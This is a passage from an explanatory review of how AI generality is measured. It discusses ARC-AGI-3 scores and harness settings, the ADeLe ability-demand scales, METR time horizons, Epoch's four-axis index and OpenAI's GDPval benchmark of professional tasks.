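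At launch, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. These models did well on most other benchmarks, so this was the kind of shared weakness that a factor analysis would miss. One possible reason is that AI reasoning depends on knowledge of the subject. The ARC Prize Foundation infers this because the fields where reasoning models can automate work are those that their training covers well and where a program can check the answers exactly. Psychologists have long found that people also reason better about familiar material, so the foundation goes too far when it adds that human reasoning is not bound by knowledge in this way.

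### The dispute over the harness

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed below 1% for a while. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and its developers were surprised that it had not done better. The model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and finished the game *Pokémon FireRed*.

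OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) put much of the blame for the low scores on the harness, the software that connected the model to the games. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, which is room for about 40 pictures of the game at 4,096 cells each.

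OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the new figure with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The comparison probably favors OpenAI, because Opus 5's score seems to come from the harder, semi-private games. Opus 5 reportedly quadrupled the record, and 30.2% is about four times the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on those games.

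ARC Prize kept the harness minimal because it did not want to credit models with the insight of a harness's designers. Before launch, it had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried those harnesses on the others. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the score was 0% with or without it. The harness evidently contained some of its designers' insight into particular games.

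Keeping a model's reasoning between moves is different, because it gives the model no hint about any game. Chollet accepted this distinction in his response to OpenAI. He ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them. Models from different companies would then run under different settings, which he thought acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

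A harness that preserves reasoning gives a fairer comparison of how models and people learn a new game, because the minimal harness also tests note-taking. Human players did not have to write down their thoughts after each move to remember them. The minimal harness does allow a kind of memory, since it carries the model's whole visible reply forward to the next turn, and a model could write down everything it needs there. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed this way.

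### GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize now reports results under both conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores of OpenAI's next major model on the semi-private games in September 2026. The "provider adapter" is the harness that preserves private reasoning and uses compaction. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
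|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort made almost no difference with the adapter but a large difference with the standard harness. Oddly, with the standard harness, the model did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. This is probably because a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it does some of its thinking privately and then loses it. If so, the left-hand column mostly shows how well Astra performs without access to some of its earlier reasoning.

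At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median excludes people who failed the level, so the comparison is with the more successful players. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it solved.

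By ARC Prize's figures, the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. Human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Later models show the same dependence on the harness. Faisal gives these results from December 2026:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

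GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by more than 20 points with the standard harness but by only 2.5 points with the adapters. The first column alone would suggest that the two models differ greatly in their ability to learn new games.

### What the jump shows

In six months, the best score on the semi-private games rose from 0.5% to 99.9%. Part of the rise came from the harness. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 37 points higher with the adapter than without it. But the harness doesn't explain the whole rise, because OpenAI's models also improved from 0.43% to 7.8% to 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions. Some of that improvement may come from better note-taking rather than better learning, though notes only help a model that has worked out something useful to record.

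Earlier models may also have had more of the necessary ability than their scores suggested. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% under standard conditions, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 98.98%.

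These scores are inflated. Whenever a game's score was below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. They could also study the public games while designing the harness. ARC Prize has released software that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the programs and plans, and it could apparently handle most of the steps once a harness specified how to organise them.

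Astra seems to need less of this help. It took notes on the positions of objects, the effect of each control and the order of planned moves, using a compressed notation that it made up as it went along. When testers gave it a separate harness in which it could run code, it built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes and later added others to handle combat and predict patrols.

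The remaining possibility is that developers trained their models on games like these. Hidden games prevent a model from memorising solutions, and new mechanics make practice on the public games less useful, but a developer could still generate thousands of its own grid games with unstated goals to train on. The contest entries show how much targeted work can achieve. Tufa Labs won a preview contest in 2025 with 12.58% and the main ARC-AGI-3 contest in 2026 with 72.56%, although the games were different. Frieder's entry, which kept files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses, reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard using a single graphics processor. Its developers built it for this kind of game but did not train it on the test games.

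Practice could also explain part of Astra's efficiency. An experienced player of puzzle games needs fewer moves than a beginner, and ARC Prize did not select its human testers for experience. Chollet's formula would correct for this by dividing by the amount of practice, but outsiders don't know how much Astra has had. OpenAI has some evidence of ability outside the ARC format. GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ends. However, the game is a sequel, so much of it would have been familiar.

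Greater ability and training on similar games could both raise scores on ARC-AGI-3, so telling them apart requires tests in a different format. For now, the scores support only the conclusion that leading models can learn the rules of an unfamiliar grid game from little experience if they can remember their own reasoning. In March 2026, no tested model did this, whatever the reason. The scores don't show whether the same is true of learning an unfamiliar job or branch of science.

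ARC Prize reads the result in much the same way, in a post that Chollet reviewed before publication. It calls Astra a "step-function change" and sees meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not call the model AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. OpenAI concludes in its July post that a score always reflects the settings and the harness as well as the model. The two readings are compatible, because the harness had hidden some of what the models could do, and the models then improved.

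ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports is due in the first quarter of 2027. It will focus on an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. Success would be harder to attribute to practice, but the tasks will also be harder to score, since an invention has no single correct answer.

### Other ways to separate reasoning from knowledge

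ARC-AGI avoids relying on knowledge by using abstract pictures. KOR-Bench (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) instead invents rules and states them in the question. Its 125 rules cover made-up operations, logic, ciphers, puzzles and stories that contradict real-world facts. For example, a question might define *a* ※ *b* as 2*a* + *b*² and ask for 3 ※ 4, which is 22. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 73% right, and GPT-4o got 58%. Since every model is given the same rules, this gap is hard to explain by knowledge of the rules themselves. But the questions only test whether a model can apply a rule it is given, while the hard part of ARC-AGI is discovering the rule.

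Researchers can also alter a familiar task so that the usual answer is wrong. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 35 is 62. In base nine, where you carry at nine instead of ten, it is 63. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 was nearly perfect at two-digit addition in base ten but much worse in base nine, although the procedure is the same. An alteration can also introduce a new difficulty, as in the dispute over analogies with a reordered alphabet, so Wu and colleagues added simple questions to check that the model had understood the changed conditions.

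Paired tests measure recall and inference on the same material. Answering "Who was the US president when Marie Curie died?" requires two facts, that she died in 1934 and that Franklin Roosevelt was president that year. A tester asks for each fact separately and then asks the combined question. Suppose a model gives both facts correctly for 80 of 100 such questions and answers 60 of the combined questions correctly, all of them among those 80. Its inference succeeds on 75% of the questions for which it recalled both facts, and its failures on the 20 remaining questions are gaps in knowledge. *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used this design on the GPT-3 family. The models failed about 40% of the combined questions for which they recalled both facts. Larger models recalled more facts but were no better at combining them.

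All these results come from models that are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026. The test designs are still useful because testers can write new rules, alterations or pairs for each generation of models.

A more drastic approach is to remove knowledge from the system instead of the test. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on only ARC puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles but only 7% of the ARC-AGI-2 ones. Faisal reports that another model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard in 2026. Case and Danger's program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, searches for short programs that reproduce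 the examples, using built-in pattern-matchers for core knowledge and no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each.

These small systems confirm that many ARC puzzles need hardly any knowledge of the world, as Chollet intended. A network trained only on coloured grids can solve a third of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on the public leaderboard, but it can't answer a question about law or write an email. Like the 2003 program that passed IQ tests, it shows that a score can reflect a narrow skill even when the test excludes knowledge.

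## The ADeLe study: rating tasks by the abilities they demand

The small programs that solve ARC puzzles but cannot write an email fit a pattern that the roboticist Hans Moravec described in *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that it was comparatively easy to make a computer play draughts or answer intelligence-test questions as well as an adult, and very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without effort and underrate how complicated they are, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels difficult. This contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, makes generality harder to measure, because how hard a task is for people may be a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

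For the questions that language models usually answer, difficulty for people and difficulty for models are related, but not closely enough to rely on. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks that involved rearranging information. They estimated how hard people would find each question, for example from the number of carries in an addition, and compared the estimates with people's own judgements. Models failed more often on the questions that people find harder, but the larger and more heavily tuned models still made mistakes on easy questions, even as they improved on hard ones. These models also evaded fewer questions than early models and more often gave plausible wrong answers, which people checking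 the answers frequently missed.

The strongest model in that study was GPT-4. The best models since then seem to resemble people more closely in this respect. In the NeuroCognition study, the test versions that were hard for people were also hard for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but not for most of the other models. Even a close match would not explain why models fail, since a question can be hard because it needs obscure knowledge, long reasoning or a lot of patience.

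### Eighteen kinds of difficulty

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) replaced the single measure of difficulty with 18 separate measures. They call their method ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". An ability demand is the level of an ability that a task requires. For example, a question might demand a lot of logic and no medical knowledge. The detailed figures below come from the March 2025 preprint, and Nature published the final version in 2026.

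| Group | What the scales rate |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | Attention and search, understanding language, expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one does and doesn't know, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Natural sciences, social sciences and humanities, formal sciences such as mathematics, applied sciences such as medicine and law, everyday knowledge |
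| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere), volume (how long a competent person would need) |

The last two scales are there because a benchmark's designers can make questions harder without requiring more ability. A model that gets a simple sum right 95% of the time will get ten such sums all right only about 60% of the time, although no single sum is harder. The volume scale measures this kind of difficulty. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

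Each of the 18 scales starts at 0, for a question that does not need the ability, and ends at 5, which stands for 5 or more. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle-school, high-school, undergraduate and graduate education. To make levels comparable across scales, Zhou and colleagues used the rule of thumb that each step up should make a correct answer about ten times rarer. About one person in 100 should be able to answer a level 3 question, and about one in 1,000 a level 4 question.

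GPT-4o rated the questions, because people would need years to rate thousands of them on 18 scales. For each scale, it received a rubric that described every level and gave three example questions for each. It then reasoned step by step about the question and chose a whole number. The questions came from 20 benchmarks in papers from 2024 and covered 63 tasks. Zhou and colleagues left out benchmarks on which models comparable to GPT-4 already scored 75% or more, and tasks that required long answers. After they removed questions of doubtful quality, 16,108 remained, so GPT-4o had to give 289,944 ratings.

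To check the ratings, five of the study's authors rated 900 cases, with three people on each. They discussed any case where their ratings differed by two levels or more, and otherwise took the majority view. The index of agreement is 0 for random ratings and 1 for perfect agreement, and 0.7 counts as good. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before their discussion, and GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86. An index of 0.86 means that two ratings typically differ by about one level.

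### From success curves to an ability profile

Once the questions have ratings, a tester can run any model on them and draw a success curve for each ability. The curve shows the proportion of questions the model answers correctly at each level of demand, and the model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Hernández-Orallo, the ADeLe study's senior author, used a similar curve to measure generality in 2021.

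Few questions demand only one ability, so Zhou and colleagues had to separate the effects of 18 demands. For each ability and level, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher. For the natural-science curve at level 3, for example, they left out any question that needed level 4 logic. For natural science, this left 3,785 of the 16,108 questions. On these, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 and an average accuracy of 62%.

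The ability score is meant to be more stable than average accuracy, which depends on how many hard questions a benchmark's designers happened to include. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding hundreds of copies of the hardest natural-science questions would lower Llama's accuracy to below 40%. Its success rate at each level and its ability score of 4.3 would not change.

One of their own examples shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D and every D is an E. What follows about A and E? The answer is nothing. They suggest a rating of 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for modelling other minds. The other numbers below are invented, and the chance of success comes from a standard S-shaped curve:

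chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − demand))

| Ability | Question's demand | Model's ability | Chance of success on that curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 4 | 5.0 | 73% |
| Knowing what one doesn't know | 3 | 3.5 | 62% |
| Understanding language | 2 | 4.5 | 92% |
| Modelling other minds | 0 | 2.0 | Not needed |

The question's highest demand is for logic, so the simplest prediction is the 73% chance of success from the logic curve. But this model is only slightly better than the question requires at recognising what it doesn't know, so it may invent a conclusion where none follows, and its real chance is probably lower. If it fails, the profile suggests a reason, which a tester can check with other questions where the right answer is that nothing follows.

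In the profiles of the study's 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models did better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at identifying relevant information and at modelling other minds, even in versions with only 7 billion parameters. Only about 300 questions tested the modelling of other minds, so the evidence on that ability is thin. In each model family with known sizes, the largest model did little better than the second-largest.

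### Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

Zhou and colleagues predicted results with a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, rather than by combining the curves by hand. The forest estimated a model's chance of success from a question's 19 ratings. They trained a separate forest for each of the 15 models, using only that model's results. For comparison, they trained a second forest on a numerical summary of the words in each question, and a small Llama model to predict the result from the question's text.

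Each predictor's score is how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Questions to predict | From demand ratings | From word summaries | From a trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
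| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the 19 ratings were as useful as the full text of the question. On unfamiliar tasks, they were more useful than the other two predictors, which had apparently learned details that did not carry over. The probabilities based on the ratings were also more realistic, differing from actual success rates on new benchmarks by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 and 12 points for the alternatives. A model's average accuracy, the figure that developers usually publish, is the same for every question, so it would score 0.5 as a predictor.

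For reasoning models, however, the advantage on new benchmarks was much smaller. The demand ratings scored 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, against 0.70 for the trained Llama model. For GPT-4o, the scores were 0.83 and 0.74. Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage to a shortage of questions hard enough to make o1 fail, which is plausible because o1 answered 84% of the battery correctly. But this also means that the study's best results concern models that were already being overtaken when the preprint appeared.

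Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the published study, puts the method's accuracy on new tasks at about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This seems to be a misreading. In the preprint, the predictor scores 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. These scores measure how well the predictor ranks questions, not the percentage of its predictions that are correct.

Other researchers have begun to reuse the ratings. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which is about measuring models' propensities as well as their abilities, uses the ratings to estimate the risk of failure before a model starts to answer.

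### Benchmarks that do not test what they claim

The same ratings can describe a benchmark before any model has taken it. A good test of logical reasoning should include questions that demand different levels of it, so that the test can separate weak models from strong ones, and should demand little of other abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks fail to meet one of these requirements. A Chinese civil service exam, which AI researchers use as a test of logic, also demands considerable ability on most of the other scales. Several tests of reasoning about time have such a narrow range of difficulty that they would barely detect an improvement in a model's ability.

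In an essay urging other researchers to adopt the method, the ADeLe Team gives 14 of the benchmarks a validity score. The score is the number of abilities that a benchmark both claims to measure and does measure, divided by the number that it either claims to measure or does measure. SciBench, which consists of university science problems, scores highest at 40%. Omni-Math, which consists of olympiad mathematics problems, scores 33%, and MMLU-Pro scores 17%. Nine of the 14 score zero, including the questions from two American admissions tests, the SAT and the LSAT.

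A zero is a weaker criticism than it looks. A benchmark must include questions across a range of levels to count as measuring an ability, but an admissions test has good reason to concentrate on the levels where its applicants differ. A test like this may rank similar models well. The criticism applies more strongly to people who treat its scores as a measure of reasoning in general. According to Microsoft, one model can score above 90% on one test labelled "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the second is far more demanding. The two scores would support opposite headlines about whether AI can reason, even though the model's ability is the same in both cases.

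### Scales written by people and applied by a model

The rule that ties levels to the share of people who can answer is weakly supported. Zhou and colleagues based it on education statistics and their own judgement rather than testing the questions on large samples of people. One of their examples contradicts it. In the Sally-Anne test, a child has to work out that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she did not see Anne move it. They suggest a rating of 4 for modelling other minds, which under their rule means that only about one person in 1,000 could answer correctly, but most children pass the test by the age of about five. Level 4 in modelling minds is therefore unlikely to be as demanding as level 4 in mathematics, so comparing models on a single scale is safer than comparing different abilities in the same profile.

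Moravec's paradox, that some tasks easy for people are hard for machines, poses a deeper problem for ADeLe. If the levels follow the proportion of people who succeed, a task that everyone can do gets low ratings on every scale, and the method predicts that a capable model will succeed. That prediction would have been wrong for early multimodal models, which did very badly at tasks like spotting what is missing from a picture. This first version of ADeLe covers only text, where such cases are rarer, and Zhou and colleagues invite others to add scales for vision and robotics. To explain failures at tasks people find effortless, those scales will need levels based on something other than human success rates.

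GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the 15 models tested, so it may have just given high ratings to questions it could not answer. Any such effect must be small, because Llama-3.1-405B, from a different company, was almost as predictable (0.87) as GPT-4o, the most predictable model (0.88). The agreement with human raters is weaker evidence than it appears, because all five were co-authors who knew what the scales were meant to capture, and some lacked the knowledge to judge the hardest questions. The predictions on new benchmarks are better evidence that the ratings capture something real, since meaningless ratings would not have helped.

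The rule about the highest demand is a problem when two demands are equally high. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of meeting a level 4 demand for logic and, independently, an 80% chance of meeting a level 4 demand for scientific knowledge. It succeeds on 80% of the questions that need only the logic and 64% of those that need both, but both kinds of question count towards the logic curve. The model's measured ability in logic therefore depends on how many mixed questions the battery contains. Zhou and colleagues accept that their selection of questions affects the results, but argue that using only pure questions would distort the results more, because there are so few of them.

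For strong models, the ability figures also depend on the assumption that success falls to zero at level 20, far above any question in the battery. This imaginary point carries half of the total weight when each curve is fitted. If a model still succeeds most of the time at level 5, its estimated ability depends largely on where the researchers placed that point. This was already true of o1 on several scales, and it would be true of the leading models of late 2026 on most of them. In the ADeLe Team's published plots, the curve for expressing ideas includes only one question at level 5. Zhou and colleagues plan to add a second rubric for levels 5 to 10, which GPT-4o or a successor would apply only to questions already rated at the top of the first.

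### Fixed scales as an alternative to factor analysis

The ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis works for people because the human population is stable and psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests. Neither is true of AI. Factor analysis detects an ability only if models differ on it, so it will miss any ability that every model in a generation has or that every model lacks. The same ability can then appear as a factor in a new generation whose models do differ on it. As an example of this problem, the team cites the conflicting results of Burnell and colleagues, who found three factors, and Ilić and Gignac, who found one.

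ADeLe avoids this problem because it defines the abilities in advance and calculates each model's profile from that model's answers alone. Testing fifty more models would not change Llama's score of 4.3 for natural science, but it could shift Llama's position on a general factor. Near-copies of models, which distort a factor analysis, don't affect ADeLe profiles either.

The method gains stability but assumes in advance how many separate abilities models have, which factor analysis tries to find out. Its 18 scales give every model 18 scores, whether models have 18 separate abilities or one. The questions' ratings on different scales are mostly only moderately correlated, which shows that the demands are distinct but not that the abilities are. A question can require algebra without chemistry, but the models that are best at algebra may also be the best at chemistry. In the study, the newest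 and strongest models had the highest abilities on most scales, which is consistent with a general factor. The preprint also reports that six of the 19 ratings predict success almost as well as all of them.

Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still be jagged, although the ADeLe team finds these two beliefs inconsistent. Models that differ mainly in overall strength can still share a weak spot. Factor analysis and ADeLe therefore complement each other, and researchers could combine them by running a large, varied set of models on the ADeLe battery and then factor-analysing their scores on the 18 abilities.

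### Human completion time

Another way to measure a task's difficulty is to time people doing it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published such a method shortly after the ADeLe preprint. It measured how long skilled people took to complete a set of tasks, most of them in software, and plotted each model's success rate against the logarithm of that time. A model's time horizon is the human completion time at which its predicted success rate is 50%. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

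METR's measure uses the same arithmetic as an ADeLe curve, with time in place of a rated demand. The ADeLe Team considers it close to their own volume scale, which also follows the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. METR measured that time, whereas ADeLe has a model estimate it. A time in minutes is also much easier to interpret than a level on a rubric, which probably helps explain the influence of METR's paper. The ADeLe Team calls it arguably the most influential paper in AI evaluation in 2025.

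However, the time a task takes people combines different kinds of difficulty. A task may take an hour because it contains one hard idea or sixty easy steps, and a model could be good at one kind and bad at the other. Moravec's paradox also applies to time. People need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, yet AI systems failed most of those puzzles for years, including years when they could write an essay that would take a person an hour. Time is a good summary of difficulty within a single field such as software, where longer tasks tend to be harder in the same ways. But two tasks from different fields that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a machine, and a list of separate demands is more likely to show why.

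### Four axes with human tiers

The same problem arose when a 2026 extension of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index added people to the scale. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI puzzles and close to chance on the graduate science questions of GPQA Diamond, while many models do the opposite. A single scale that gives each benchmark one difficulty and each test-taker one ability cannot reproduce both patterns, because the harder benchmark must be harder for everyone.

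The extended index therefore gives every test-taker four abilities. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability and a single threshold, and the expected score depends on how far the weighted sum of abilities exceeds that threshold:

expected score = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *S*(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + *w*₄*a*₄ − *d*)

Here *a*₁ to *a*₄ are the abilities, *w*₁ to *w*₄ are the benchmark's weights, *d* is the threshold, *c* is the score from guessing and *S* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Because the abilities are added together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This differs from ADeLe's simplest prediction, which depends only on a task's highest demand. A version in which a benchmark required all its abilities at once did not produce a stable result.

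The index treats nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the models. Its four axes got their names after the analysis, from the benchmarks most closely tied to each. The results describe the models available in late August 2026:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average humans, below experts |
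| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and office tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering tests | BoolQ, OpenBookQA | Unknown, because nobody has run the leading models on them |

The four-axis version fit held-out scores much better than a single scale did. This is good evidence that one number cannot describe people and models together, but weaker evidence about models alone, because much of the single scale's misfit comes from differences between people and models. The science result also partly reflects breadth of recall. On a chemistry test, experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%, but few chemists would take that as proof that the model does better research.

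The positions of the human groups are much less certain than the table suggests. Only 6% of the score matrix contains data, and repeated runs of the analysis initially produced different sets of axes. The runs agreed on the axes only after two assumptions were added: that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, with the best models below the average human on fluid intelligence. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 came out a few weeks later, so the comparison on fluid intelligence may already be out of date.

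## GDPval: measuring generality by the paid work AI can do

ADeLe, DeepMind's framework and "A Definition of AGI" all start from a list of abilities, and researchers disagree about which abilities to include. OpenAI's charter avoids this disagreement by defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. To apply this definition, a tester needs only a list of the work people are paid for and a way to check how much of it a system can do. The definition applies whether the system relies on reasoning, memory or something with no human counterpart.

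O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, lists the tasks that workers perform in each occupation. In 2025 OpenAI used it to build GDPval, a benchmark of realistic assignments from 44 occupations.

### How OpenAI chose and graded the tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, including manufacturing, finance, healthcare and government. Within each sector, the paper selects the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. GPT-4o classified every O*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation counted as mostly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, with more weight given to tasks that are frequent, important or relevant to the job.

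Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished work the professional produced. The median task takes a professional about four hours. In one, the sound technician of a touring band must produce a one-page plan of the stage, showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor. OpenAI has published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five for each occupation.

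Graders from the same occupation see the request and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and rank them. A model wins if the grader prefers its work to the professional's, and ties if the grader finds them equally good. The win-or-tie rate counts ties in the model's favour, so a model that matches the professionals scores above 50%. If 14% of comparisons are ties, a model that wins as often as it loses scores 57%.

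Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. The strongest models came close to parity in government, retail and wholesale trade, but in some occupations every model did badly. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham's review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

More recent scores are Elo ratings from Artificial Analysis, which runs models on the 220 public tasks and has a panel of judges compare their work in pairs. As in chess, a lead of 400 points normally means odds of 10 to 1. In late November 2026, its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The margins of error are about 25 points, so the three are effectively tied. A model rated 1,866 would be expected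 to beat the reference model, rated 1,600, about 82% of the time. The rating does not measure how often the model would beat a professional, because the comparison does not include professionals' work.

### What a win is worth

The grading is imprecise. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time, and some could probably guess which work came from a model, since Grok, for instance, occasionally referred to itself by name. Work that lost the comparison can also still be usable. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated nearly half of its attempts acceptable but weaker than the professional's, preferred the model's work in 23% of cases, and rated about 29% bad or catastrophic.

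The time a model saves also depends on how long its work takes to check. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average time for a professional to complete a public task at 404 minutes, and to review a model's attempt at 109 minutes. GPT-5 won 39% of the time, so a professional who tried it first would have to redo the other 61% of tasks. The average time per task would be 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 355 minutes, plus a few minutes for the model. The professional would work only 1.12 times as fast, although the model alone was 90 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the professional would have been slower than without it. At a win rate of 74%, the professional would work nearly twice as fast.

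### How the weighting changes the total

OpenAI's definition refers to "most" economically valuable work, so whether an AI system meets it depends on how testers add up different kinds of work. Here are three occupations with invented numbers. Each occupation's wage bill is workers × hourly wage × 2,080 hours, the formula Patwardhan and colleagues use for jobs paid by the hour.

| Occupation | Workers | Hourly wage | Annual wage bill | Share of tasks AI can do |
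|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 2 million | $75 | $312 billion | 90% |
| Customer service staff | 2 million | $25 | $104 billion | 60% |
| Home carers | 6 million | $15 | $187 billion | 10% |

If all the tasks within an occupation take equally long, the totals are:

| Weighting | All three occupations | Without home carers |
|---|---|---|
| Every occupation equally | 53% | 75% |
| By hours worked | 36% | 75% |
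| By wages | 60% | 82.5% |

The same system does most of the work by two of these measures but little more than a third by the other. Measuring by wages raises its score because it is best at the highest-paid job, while measuring by hours lowers it because most of the workers are carers, whose work it does less well. GDPval would exclude the carers because their work is mainly physical, which would raise all three totals. A stricter rule that counted a job only if AI could do every task in it would give zero.

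Task length matters too. Suppose the one developer task in ten that AI can't do takes up half of developers' time. AI then covers 50% of their hours instead of 90%, and the wage-weighted total falls from 60% to 39%. This is a realistic worry, because in GDPval's first results models did best on tasks under two hours and worse as tasks got longer.

GDPval's public set has the same number of tasks for every occupation, so a plain average weights all occupations equally, however many people work in them. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value AI produces per unit of energy, therefore reweights the tasks by each sector's share of GDP and each occupation's share of employment within its sector.

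### Whole projects instead of tasks

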